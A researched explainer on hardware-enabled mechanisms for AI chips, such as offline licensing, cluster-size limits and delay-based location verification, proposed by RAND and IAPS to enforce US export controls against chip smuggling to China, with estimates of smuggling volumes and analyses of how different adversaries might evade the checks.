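# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips in the reports of RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

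## What the reports are and what problem they address

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs, are security features in AI chips, or in equipment attached to them, that can report where a chip is and how it is used, or limit that use. Much of the written analysis of them comes from RAND, a large US nonprofit policy research organisation, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a smaller and newer one. Both have studied HEMs mainly as a way to enforce US export controls, the rules on who outside the United States may buy the chips used to train and run advanced AI models.

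The US Department of Commerce first restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022, and tightened the restrictions a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces them. Entry 3A090 on the bureau's list of controlled goods covers the chips themselves. Whether a chip falls under it depends on the chip's "total processing performance", roughly the trillions of operations it can carry out per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, which work together with limits on performance density (the same score divided by the chip's area). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800, more than three times the highest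 threshold.

The companion entry, 4A090, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the upper tier of 3A090, according to the BIS rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). A server holding eight H100s is a 4A090 item. The rule also requires a licence for some sales to unrestricted countries if the exporter knows that the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad and training models there. The legality of a shipment can therefore depend on where the chip ends up and who ultimately owns the company using it, and both can change after the sale.

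### Why the controls are hard to enforce

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne write in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that export control officials have no accurate and reliable way to know where chips are in use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described a consequence in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Because officials cannot tell a harmless user from a dangerous one after export, they apply blanket controls, and many harmless buyers need licences too.

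Enforcement is limited and happens mostly before export. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the bureau's list of restricted organisations, and look for warning signs, such as a product that doesn't suit the customer's stated use. Neither check is very effective against a newly created company. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose it.

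Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a forbidden place or user. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes one case, reported by The Information. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a local data centre so that any visiting Nvidia staff would find the chips where they were supposed to be. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

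The chip companies are in the best position to notice this, but they have limited reason to look. Nvidia typically sells to firms that assemble servers, which then sell through distributors and resellers, sometimes in several layers. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without showing that the company knew, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist conclude that the law rewards companies for doing minimal checks.

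BIS has few people to investigate. It had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist compare its 2024 enforcement budget of $55 million with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably earned from just three reported cases. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges that even this would not fully close the gap.

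More inspectors would help, but inspection has limits. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the participants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who counts servers in a data centre learns little if the servers are fakes, which is a large part of the appeal of getting proof from the chip itself.

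### How many chips reach China

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS published the estimate in collaboration with IAPS. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation rather than a count of chips. In such a simulation, the modeller sets a range for each unknown quantity, draws a random value from each range, combines the values into a total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of totals.

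The model has two smuggling routes. In the first, vendors inside China sell chips that shell companies have bought abroad in modest batches. Grunewald and Fist found about 70 such vendors through press reports and their own searches of Chinese marketplaces, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the second, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing 40 to 99 percent of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist estimated a 75 percent chance that the vendor route is the only major one, a 20 percent chance that both routes operate, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

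Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, the monthly sales of a typical vendor. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives about 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month, or 118,000 a year in total, which is close to the published median. But the news reports that Grunewald and Fist compiled suggest an average of only about 200 chips per vendor per *year*. At that rate, seventy vendors would sell 14,000. To reach 140,000, orders of hundreds or thousands of chips, which some smugglers described to reporters, would have to be fairly common, and they may be. Reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, which would make the estimate too high, but the most professional smugglers may never talk to a reporter, which would make it too low. Grunewald and Fist also acknowledge that they modelled the ways smuggling could succeed more than the ways it could fail.

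Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 "H100-equivalents" to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so one newer chip counts as more than one H100. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's central estimate is 169,000 actual chips, close to the earlier estimate of 140,000.

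That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because half of the Epoch AI model reuses the earlier vendor ranges. The other half starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or are missing, and scales this up on the guess that about a quarter of all diversion is discovered. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of the starting figure. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. If either allegation were badly overstated, this half of the estimate would fall sharply.

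Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on vendors' claims or a guessed detection rate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs figures also differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and appears where one would expect it. The purchases that researchers can document individually add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

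So the true number could be several times higher or lower than any of the medians. It is much harder to argue that there is no problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but the following spring CyberScoop reported that federal prosecutors had charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips.

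### What counts as a hardware-enabled mechanism

RAND defines a HEM broadly, as a security feature in an AI chip or related hardware that carries out or supports a policy on acceptable use. The definition covers features that only help a chip's owner prove something about the chip, as well as features that shut the chip down. It doesn't specify who sets the policy. CNAS points out that the category includes both good and bad designs, and gives the Clipper chip as a cautionary example. This US National Security Agency device had a built-in back door through which officials could reach private data.

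Nearly all the proposals rely on three ideas from computer security, all of which are already in an iPhone. The simplest is firmware, the low-level software that runs on a device's own chips and starts before the operating system. Manufacturers can update firmware after sale, so they can add a HEM that consists only of new firmware to chips that customers already own.

Firmware can enforce restrictions only if the holder of the device cannot replace it with a version that lacks them. The root of trust is meant to prevent this. It is the protected part of a chip that holds the chip's secret key, and it is called a root because the other security features rely on it. In the iPhone, Apple's protected hardware includes a module called the Secure Enclave, whose keys the rest of the phone cannot read. When the phone starts, the hardware checks that Apple has digitally signed the firmware and does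 not run it otherwise. Each piece of software then checks the next. An attacker who extracts the secret key or defeats the first check can undermine everything that depends on it.

Remote attestation uses the same protected key to show a distant party that a device is genuine. For example, a bank's server can check that it is dealing with a real iPhone by sending the phone a random number. The phone signs the number with a key that never leaves the protected hardware, and the server checks the signature against a certificate from Apple. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a real iPhone, and because the number is new each time, an old reply cannot be reused. An AI chip can do the same and add a fingerprint of the firmware it is running, so that the distant party can check the firmware as well as the chip's identity.

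Brass and Aarne illustrate attestation with another feature of mobile phones. Every phone has a unique identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen devices. A regulator might use a register of chips in a similar way, although a number alone is weaker evidence than a signature because a thief may be able to copy or change the number. Brass and Aarne treat location verification, in which a chip's owner proves roughly where the chip is, as a special kind of remote attestation.

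Much of this already exists in AI chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) finds many of the necessary features in products from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Apple. But manufacturers do not usually design the commercial versions to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A phone's owner generally wants the phone's protections to work, whereas someone holding a smuggled chip has physical access to it and wants to defeat its protections.

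### The main reports

The earliest of the main reports is *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. It responds to the October 2023 rule in which BIS asked the public for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and added that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. Kulp and colleagues asked whether HEMs could justify exempting chips that would otherwise fall under 3A090 and 4A090. They examined Offline Licensing, under which a chip works fully only while it holds an unused licence, and Fixed Set, which restricts the chips that a buyer can network together at high speed.

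The aim was to permit more sales as well as to block some. CNAS proposed a similar bargain in the same month, recommending that the Commerce Department promise chip companies future access to export markets if they built in specified security features. A HEM must be more reliable for the first aim than for the second. If the government exempts a chip because of its HEM, the chip goes lawfully to a buyer whom the government does not trust, and the HEM may be the main obstacle to forbidden use. A HEM that only helps to catch smugglers can fail fairly often and still be worth having. Avellar argues that verification methods in general are useful if they make evasion harder, even if evasion remains possible.

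BIS has since loosened the controls without requiring such hardware as a condition of a general exemption. In January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register 2026). Nvidia's H200 falls within those limits.

Kulp, Siu and Lennart Heim published a second report from the RAND project in RAND's conference-proceedings series in June 2025. Kulp also co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) in a personal capacity. That paper draws on an interdisciplinary workshop and focuses instead on how AI developers could use HEMs to give verifiable reports of their own training, including how much computing power they used and how the chips were arranged.

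In a 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne explained location verification and compared ways of doing it. They hoped that better tracking would reduce the need for export bans on whole countries. The institute's 2026 verification report, by Avellar and co-authors, is a practical guide for policymakers to methods that could be in place within about a year. It sorts them by whether they verify the chips' location, the user's identity, or how the chips are used. Only some of the methods involve the chip itself. Others include video inspections and checks of corporate records, so the report is useful for judging what hardware adds to ordinary enforcement.

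CNAS published several closely related works. Aarne wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and CNAS released it in collaboration with IAPS. Burga, an IAPS fellow, co-wrote the CNAS working paper of December 2024. Erich Grunewald, co-author of the smuggling estimate, works at IAPS, and Fist is affiliated with CNAS. Brass and Aarne credit Heim with one of the ideas in their paper. These researchers read and help each other, so agreement between their reports should count for less than agreement between unconnected researchers.

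## How the mechanisms work

The mechanisms in the RAND and IAPS reports either limit what a chip can do or report a fact about it. RAND's Offline Licensing stops or slows a chip that has no licence, and its Fixed Set prevents a chip from exchanging data quickly with chips outside its set. IAPS's location verification reports roughly where a chip is, and officials then decide what to do. A government could also combine location verification with limits. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses networking speed if nobody can verify its location, much as some printer cartridges work only in one part of the world.

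Mistakes do more harm when a mechanism limits a chip's use than when it only reports on the chip. A location report that wrongly puts a compliant data centre under suspicion wastes some of an investigator's time, but the same mistake in a region lock stops the data centre from working.

Avellar calls the three kinds of verification end-location, end-user and end-use checks. The options for end-location checks are on-site inspections, video inspections and timing the chip's replies to distant servers. For end-user checks, exporters can search corporate filings for hidden owners. For end-use checks, they can compare the customer's declared use with its known line of business.

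Timing replies is the only one of these methods that involves the chip itself. A chip can prove its identity with a secret key, but the key doesn't show who owns the company renting the chip. Timing also provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar suggests using timing as an initial warning, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

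### Offline Licensing

The licence in Offline Licensing is a small digital file, unrelated to an export licence from BIS. The chip checks the file itself, without a network connection. Kulp and colleagues divided the mechanism into three parts: the licence, a meter that counts the chip's use, and a throttle that acts when the licence runs out. O'Gara, Kulp and others summarise these parts in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

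Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned this outline into a specific design that needs only new firmware. Each licence contains its serial number, the chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it allows. The regulator signs it with a private key so that nobody else can make a valid one. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days on an H100 running at a little under two billion cycles a second.

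The chip then goes through the following steps:

1. It starts up, checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowed cycles to its meter. If no licence passes, the chip does no computing and displays a request for one.
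4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Each licence includes the chip's identity, so that an owner cannot use one licence on thousands of chips, and a serial number, so that it cannot be reused on the same chip. An owner can load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions. If a data centre has no internet connection, the owner could email the regulator a list of chip identities and carry the licences in by hand.

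Kulp and colleagues list many other things a meter could count, including hours of operation, energy, arithmetic operations, and data moving to memory or between chips. Some of these would allow a regulator to target particular uses. For instance, a licence that counted data moving between chips would run out quickly in large-scale training and slowly in work on a single chip. Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and they are a close substitute for time. Clock cycles don't distinguish one kind of work from another, but this design only has to switch chips on or off.

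The throttle can also vary in scope. It could slow only memory transfers, or it could stop the chip completely, as Petrie's does. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, is a commercial precedent.

Keeping a secure record of used licences is difficult. An owner who could erase the record could use one licence forever. Petrie's more secure option stores the record in fuses, tiny components that can't be restored once the chip blows them. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and blew one for each licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. The chip also loses the rest of its current licence whenever it powers off, so every restart would use up another fuse. Longer licences would help, but they would also let a smuggler use a chip for longer on licences they already had. Alternatively,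 the chip could generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. This would remove the need for a record, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a hardware version of this last idea. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control an essential operation and each need a fresh licence. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip, whereas the firmware version has single points of failure. The hardware version would work only in newly designed chips.

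Petrie makes "off" the default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, but a regulator can always stop issuing licences.

The weakness of Offline Licensing is that a licence is a file, which its holder can send to someone else. The Malaysian shell company described earlier could have applied for licences in its own name and emailed them to the chips' real users in China. Offline Licensing would not have uncovered the fraud, though it would have forced the company to keep lying to the regulator and given the regulator a way to cut the chips off after discovering the fraud. Petrie recommends unannounced inspections where possible, and a regulator could also require proof of location before issuing each licence.

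### Fixed Set

Fixed Set limits how many chips can work together. Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of chips or more, which constantly exchange data over fast connections. The manufacturer assembles a smaller group of chips into a "pod" and authorises each chip to connect at high speed only to the others in it. Connections to anything outside the pod are slow. The chips test for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. Inside the pod everything runs at full speed, so the buyer can still use existing models or train small ones.

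By a rough calculation, this limit could stretch a large training run from months to decades. If a pod contains 256 H100s and achieves 40 percent of their theoretical speed, it performs about 10^17 operations a second. It would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs. A hundred pods would need less than four months if the buyer could connect them properly.

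The mechanism therefore relies on each pod's slow outside connection, which does not limit work that divides easily into separate jobs. A buyer with a hundred pods can run a hundred copies of a chatbot, because the copies need to exchange little data. Training is harder to divide, but each pod can train its own copy of a model on different data, and the pods can periodically average their results.

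How well this works depends on how often the pods must communicate. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored in two bytes each. A full update is then 200 gigabytes and takes 200 seconds to send at one gigabyte a second. If the pods exchange updates after every ten-second training step, they spend about 95 percent of their time waiting, compared with about 4 percent if they exchange updates every 500 steps. Exchanging updates less often may produce a worse model, but researchers are improving the methods. O'Gara and colleagues expect such decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size much more than it weakens licensing or location verification. They also note that a few compromised devices could connect the pods, so an attacker might not need to break every chip.

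Repairs are also difficult, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and a pod that accepts only its original chips cannot easily accept a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed. This is more practical for honest owners, but attackers could try to change the limit.

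No component is an obvious choice for counting the chips in a cluster, because an individual chip or network switch can generally detect only its immediate neighbours. One solution is to encrypt all the data leaving each chip and give the decryption keys only to a permitted number of other chips. The H100 has hardware to encrypt its connection to the server's main processor, but encrypting its faster connections to other AI chips would probably require new hardware.

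### Three ways to locate a chip

Brass and Aarne compare three kinds of location method. In the first, a device works out its own location and reports it, as a phone does with GPS, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. The second infers the location from nearby networks, such as cell towers and wifi routers, and is typically accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in cities. Delay-based methods, the third kind, estimate the location from the time a device takes to answer landmarks, which are servers in known places. They are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

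Brass and Aarne nevertheless prefer to measure delay, because the more precise methods are easy to spoof. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have built equipment that can fake them for about $200. Another team used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the attack. GPS also works poorly inside data centres. Network evidence is not much better, since a user can route internet traffic through another country, and reading cell or wifi signals would typically require an antenna on the chip.

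Delay-based verification can probably use security hardware that AI chips already have. A landmark server requests a signed reply from the chip, as in any remote attestation, and measures how long it takes to arrive. The chip's owner can easily delay the reply, but speeding it up is much harder. The method's low precision is often acceptable because export control officials mainly need to know whether the chip is in China, not its exact location.

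### The distance bound

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the chip's distance from the landmark in kilometres is at most

D = 200T

The time a chip takes to reply to a landmark sets a maximum on the distance between them, because signals travel through fibre at a limited speed. The landmark can time the whole round trip and halve it, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's clock. Indirect cables and slow equipment delay the reply, which makes this maximum larger than the true distance, never smaller.

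Brass and Aarne give the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between them, so the chip is within 933 kilometres of Osaka. This estimate is loose, since Tokyo is about 400 kilometres away. But it narrowly excludes China, whose nearest territory, by the borders with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 kilometres from Osaka.

In the second half of the example, the Japanese buyer resells the chip to a restricted company in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 kilometres. That circle contains nearly all of China, so officials cannot rule out diversion and should investigate.

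Brass and Aarne took these times from WonderNetwork, a network testing company whose *Global Ping Statistics* lists the average of 30 pings between each pair of cities. According to *Global Ping Statistics Yangon and Tokyo*, the company uses the standard Unix program ping, which measures round trips. Brass and Aarne call their figures one-way but don't explain how they got one-way times. If the figures are really for round trips, every distance calculated from them is twice what it should be.

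They probably halved the published times. A signal would take about 4 milliseconds to travel from Tokyo to Osaka and back through perfectly straight fibre, so a round trip of 4.665 milliseconds would require an almost ideal cable. A round trip of 9.33 milliseconds is much more plausible. If they forgot to halve the times, the correct radii are about 467 and 2,424 kilometres. Both conclusions would still hold, since Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka.

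### The cost of a stricter bound

The formula uses the speed of a signal in fibre, but radio and laser links can be faster. To allow for them, an official can instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed.

However, this makes every radius half as large again. The chip in Tokyo could now be anywhere within about 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, an area that includes much of northeastern China and just reaches Shanghai, so its honest owner can no longer prove that it is outside China. (This is the only result that would change if the published times were never halved, because the radius would then be 700 kilometres.) After some experiments with real network times, Brass and Aarne expected such failures to be common, perhaps occurring in more than half of cases.

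A closer landmark would often solve the problem. Under the stricter bound, a reply must reach Osaka in less than 3.2 milliseconds to exclude China, which is easy for a chip in Osaka but hard for one in Tokyo. Near a border, even a local landmark may not be enough. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within a third of a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

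A slow reply does not show where the chip is. The 24.24 milliseconds in the Shanghai example could just as well come from a chip in Tokyo on a congested network, or from one in Osaka whose owner deliberately delayed the answer. Replies can also be slow because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

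A fast reply can show that a chip is within the permitted distance, but a slow reply does not prove that it is outside. A regulator could treat every chip without a fast enough reply as suspect, but many of the suspects would be honest customers with poor connections. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time is a somewhat better sign that someone has moved it, although the data centre may have changed its network provider. More elaborate methods combine estimates from many landmarks and can reduce the median error to less than 10 kilometres with excellent coverage. But they depend on typical relationships between delay and distance, so their estimates are less secure than a simple upper limit on distance.

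### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Offline Licensing, Fixed Set and location verification each check something narrow, such as a count of clock cycles, a list of permitted chips or a reply time. Some of the same researchers have proposed a much more general mechanism, intended for use in international agreements on AI. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call it "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, in *Interim Report* (2024). The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two main requirements for the mechanism. There must be no workable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

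Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the components in *Part II* of a later series. A separate "Guarantee Processor" monitors the AI chip, and an enclosure protects both from tampering. The Guarantee Processor compares the chip's work with the current rules. It can then block the work or sign a certificate that shows the owner followed the rules without revealing the owner's data. In the most robust design, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the Guarantee Processor. One way to build this would be to modify the network card, which already handles traffic between servers.

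The rules could include a licensing requirement or a limit on the size of computations, so flexHEG could perform the functions of both RAND mechanisms. It could also do things that they cannot, such as counting the total operations in a training run across many chips. If smaller training runs later became dangerous, the authorities could lower the limit for chips already in use.

That power is also the main reason for a buyer to be wary. The buyer of a Fixed Set pod knows at purchase what the pod will be unable to do, while the buyer of a flexHEG chip has to trust whoever can change the rules for as long as the chip is in service. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if enough parties, named in advance, have approved it. They also want the design to be open source so that outsiders can look for back doors. But an update could itself change the rules for approving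 later updates, so the initial choice of parties matters a great deal.

FlexHEG is also much harder to build. Petrie's licensing firmware only has to count clock cycles, but FlexHEG's Guarantee Processor has to analyze enough of the chip's work to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. It could do this partly by spot checks. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the company's newest generation when they wrote.

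## Which adversaries the mechanisms must withstand

How secure these designs must be depends on who will try to defeat them. A US cloud company has a lot to lose if a regulator catches it faking a report, while a foreign intelligence agency may lose nothing. Both count as "adversaries" in computer security, where, as CNAS explains, the term covers anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, whether or not they are otherwise hostile.

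### Three classes of adversary

In their IAPS report on location verification, Brass and Aarne use three classes of adversary from Aarne, Fist and Withers's *Secure, Governable Chips*.

| Class | Resources | Attitude to discovery | Typical members | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Low | Very keen to avoid it | US technology companies | Basic security measures |
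| Covertly adversarial | Moderate to high | Prefer to avoid it | International shell companies; companies with suspicious ties to hostile governments | Exceptionally secure software or hardware |
| Openly adversarial | High | Indifferent | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | Provably secure software or hardware |

Even GPS may be good enough for companies in the minimally adversarial class, because they would gain little from faking GPS signals and could expect punishment if caught.

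Most known smuggling belongs in the covert class. The Malaysian shell company kept up a front for visitors, and in the Super Micro case, Avellar reports, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Such deception makes sense only if the smugglers have something to lose from being discovered.

The protection listed for the openly adversarial class is more an ideal than a specification. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara and colleagues recommend mathematical proofs for the most critical software but doubt that anyone could prove every component secure in all relevant circumstances.

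### A shell company that works for a government

An adversary's resources and its fear of discovery can vary separately, so the table is not a single scale from companies to states. For example, a shell company that secretly buys chips for a government may have a state's money and engineers behind it, like an openly adversarial actor. But it behaves like a covert one, because it has to hide its purpose or exporters will stop selling to it.

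An adversary may become less cautious after delivery. Once the chips reach the government, the exporter can't take them back, and the government can replace the shell company cheaply. If the regulator checks the chips' location only once, the buyer can stop hiding after the check. But if the chips need a new licence every week, as they might under Offline Licensing, the buyer has a continuing reason to hide. So an adversary's class depends partly on the mechanism, and a regulator can keep an adversary cautious by making sure it always has something to lose if caught.

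Avellar instead sorts adversaries by role: well-resourced entities with links to a state, commercial buyers who use shell companies or intermediaries, and companies that exist mainly to broker forbidden sales. These types are easy to recognise in real cases, but they don't show how much each adversary fears discovery. They also overlap, since a government's shell company fits at least two of them.

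Avellar rates delay-based location verification as difficult, though not impossible, for all three types of adversary to evade. Brass and Aarne are less confident, concluding that even the best delay-based methods will not always locate a chip correctly when a covert or open adversary holds it. They are more hopeful about the narrower task of showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. Avellar's ratings are based on judgement, not tests, so the more cautious view seems safer for now.

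### RAND's analysis of threats

Kulp and colleagues found in a 2024 RAND paper that Nvidia had built the H100's security features for clouds in which several customers share the same machines, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). These features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. They make circumvention somewhat more expensive but do not fully prevent it. Kulp and colleagues called for more research into keeping HEMs secure while an adversary physically holds them.

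RAND divides Offline Licensing into a licence, a meter and a throttle. An attacker could forge or reuse a licence, make the meter undercount, or stop the throttle from acting. Cryptographic signatures protect the licence fairly well. The meter and the throttle are harder to protect because they are physical parts of a chip that the attacker owns.

The IAPS classes can be used to decide how much protection a policy needs, and the RAND analysis to judge how much a current chip has. Together they cast doubt on the exemptions that RAND considered, because these would give covert or open adversaries physical possession of the chips, and the H100's protections were weakest in that situation.

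Kulp has since adopted the three classes, as a co-author of O'Gara's paper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), covers a harder case, in which states are determined to hide that they are breaking an agreement. Such a state has the resources of an open adversary and the caution of a covert one, like the government behind the shell company. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could probably circumvent both the security features inside chips and the monitoring devices attached to them. They therefore propose adding sources of evidence that don't depend on hardware, such as whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

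### Where an attack could fall

An attack on a location check or a licensing scheme could fall in four places:

- The chip: anyone who copies its secret key can have another device answer in its place.
- The network path: the chip's owner may be able to make replies arrive later, or sometimes earlier, than the regulator expects.
- The landmarks: an attacker who controls one of these servers can falsify the times it reports.
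- The licence issuer: an attacker who deceives it, or steals its signing key, can obtain valid licences for smuggled chips.

Late replies leave a chip under suspicion, but early replies are more serious because they make the chip seem closer to the landmark than it is.

Attacks on landmarks and licence issuers can affect many chips at once. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an adversary who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a device's estimated location by about 700 kilometres. They warn that landmarks inside China would make the estimates more precise but would be easier for the Chinese military to reach. However, the regulator can guard its own servers and signing keys, while it has to leave the chip with its owner.

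### Why borders are the hard case

Suppose a Russian company registers a chip in Gdansk and runs it in Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometres away. The distance adds about half a millisecond each way, but congestion or an indirect cable could easily add as much. The company would hardly need to fake anything, because its replies would look like those of a chip in Gdansk with a mediocre connection. A stricter time limit would also catch many honest customers in Gdansk.

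Adversaries can make location estimates even less accurate by deliberately adding delay. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study of attacks that moved a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection, and a higher chance over shorter distances.

Cheating is much harder over long distances. If a chip is supposed to be in Canada but is in South Africa, its owner would have to add so much delay to make both places plausible that the delay would look suspicious. The smuggling route through Malaysia resembles this case more than the Gdansk one. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, and a signal in fibre needs almost 10 milliseconds to travel that far. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur were set to accept only replies that arrived within a small fraction of that time, no chip in China could reply fast enough.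 The smuggler would have to copy the chip's key or take over the landmark instead.

So the border problem is serious for Poland and, to a lesser degree, for South Korea, since Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao, China. It matters less for Malaysia and Singapore, which appear in several of the largest reported smuggling cases.

### Is an imperfect check worth having?

Brass and Aarne expect capable adversaries to succeed sometimes, but argue that "something is better than nothing". They compare location verification to a spam filter, which misses the cleverest messages but is worth using because it stops many crude ones. Some smugglers will make mistakes, such as reporting a location in the middle of the ocean. More careful smugglers will have to build and maintain a system for faking locations, which makes an illicit data centre more expensive to run.

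Smugglers also have to fool the location checks repeatedly. If each check has only a 1 percent chance of exposing a false location, the chance of at least one exposure over 100 independent checks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The true figure would be lower because real checks would not be fully independent: a trick that works once will probably work again. But networks change, so the smuggler has to keep adapting.

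A chip registry, which records each chip's owner and declared location, would make smuggling harder. A smuggled chip would have to appear to be at its declared address rather than just anywhere outside China, so smugglers would need chips whose declared addresses are within a few hundred kilometres of their real location. Brass and Aarne think this would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries other than states.

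*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues only that location checks and periodic authorisation in firmware would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, and that export controls would still be necessary.

### The objection from states

The case for imperfect checks relies heavily on fear of discovery, and a government that already has the chips may not have any. It may also be able to use one successful method on a great many chips. If F is the cost of finding a method, c the cost of applying it to one chip, and N the number of chips the attacker has to break, then

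total cost = F + cN

If all the chips share a firmware flaw, c could be close to zero. If finding the flaw cost as much as the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian order, it would double the cost of that order but add less than 2 percent to the cost of 140,000 such chips, roughly the number that smugglers may have moved to China in 2024.

Ansari replies that physical attacks do not scale like this. He distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states, and argues that only states are likely to have the specialised laboratories needed to alter an individual chip's circuits. Even for states, altering thousands of chips would be economically implausible.

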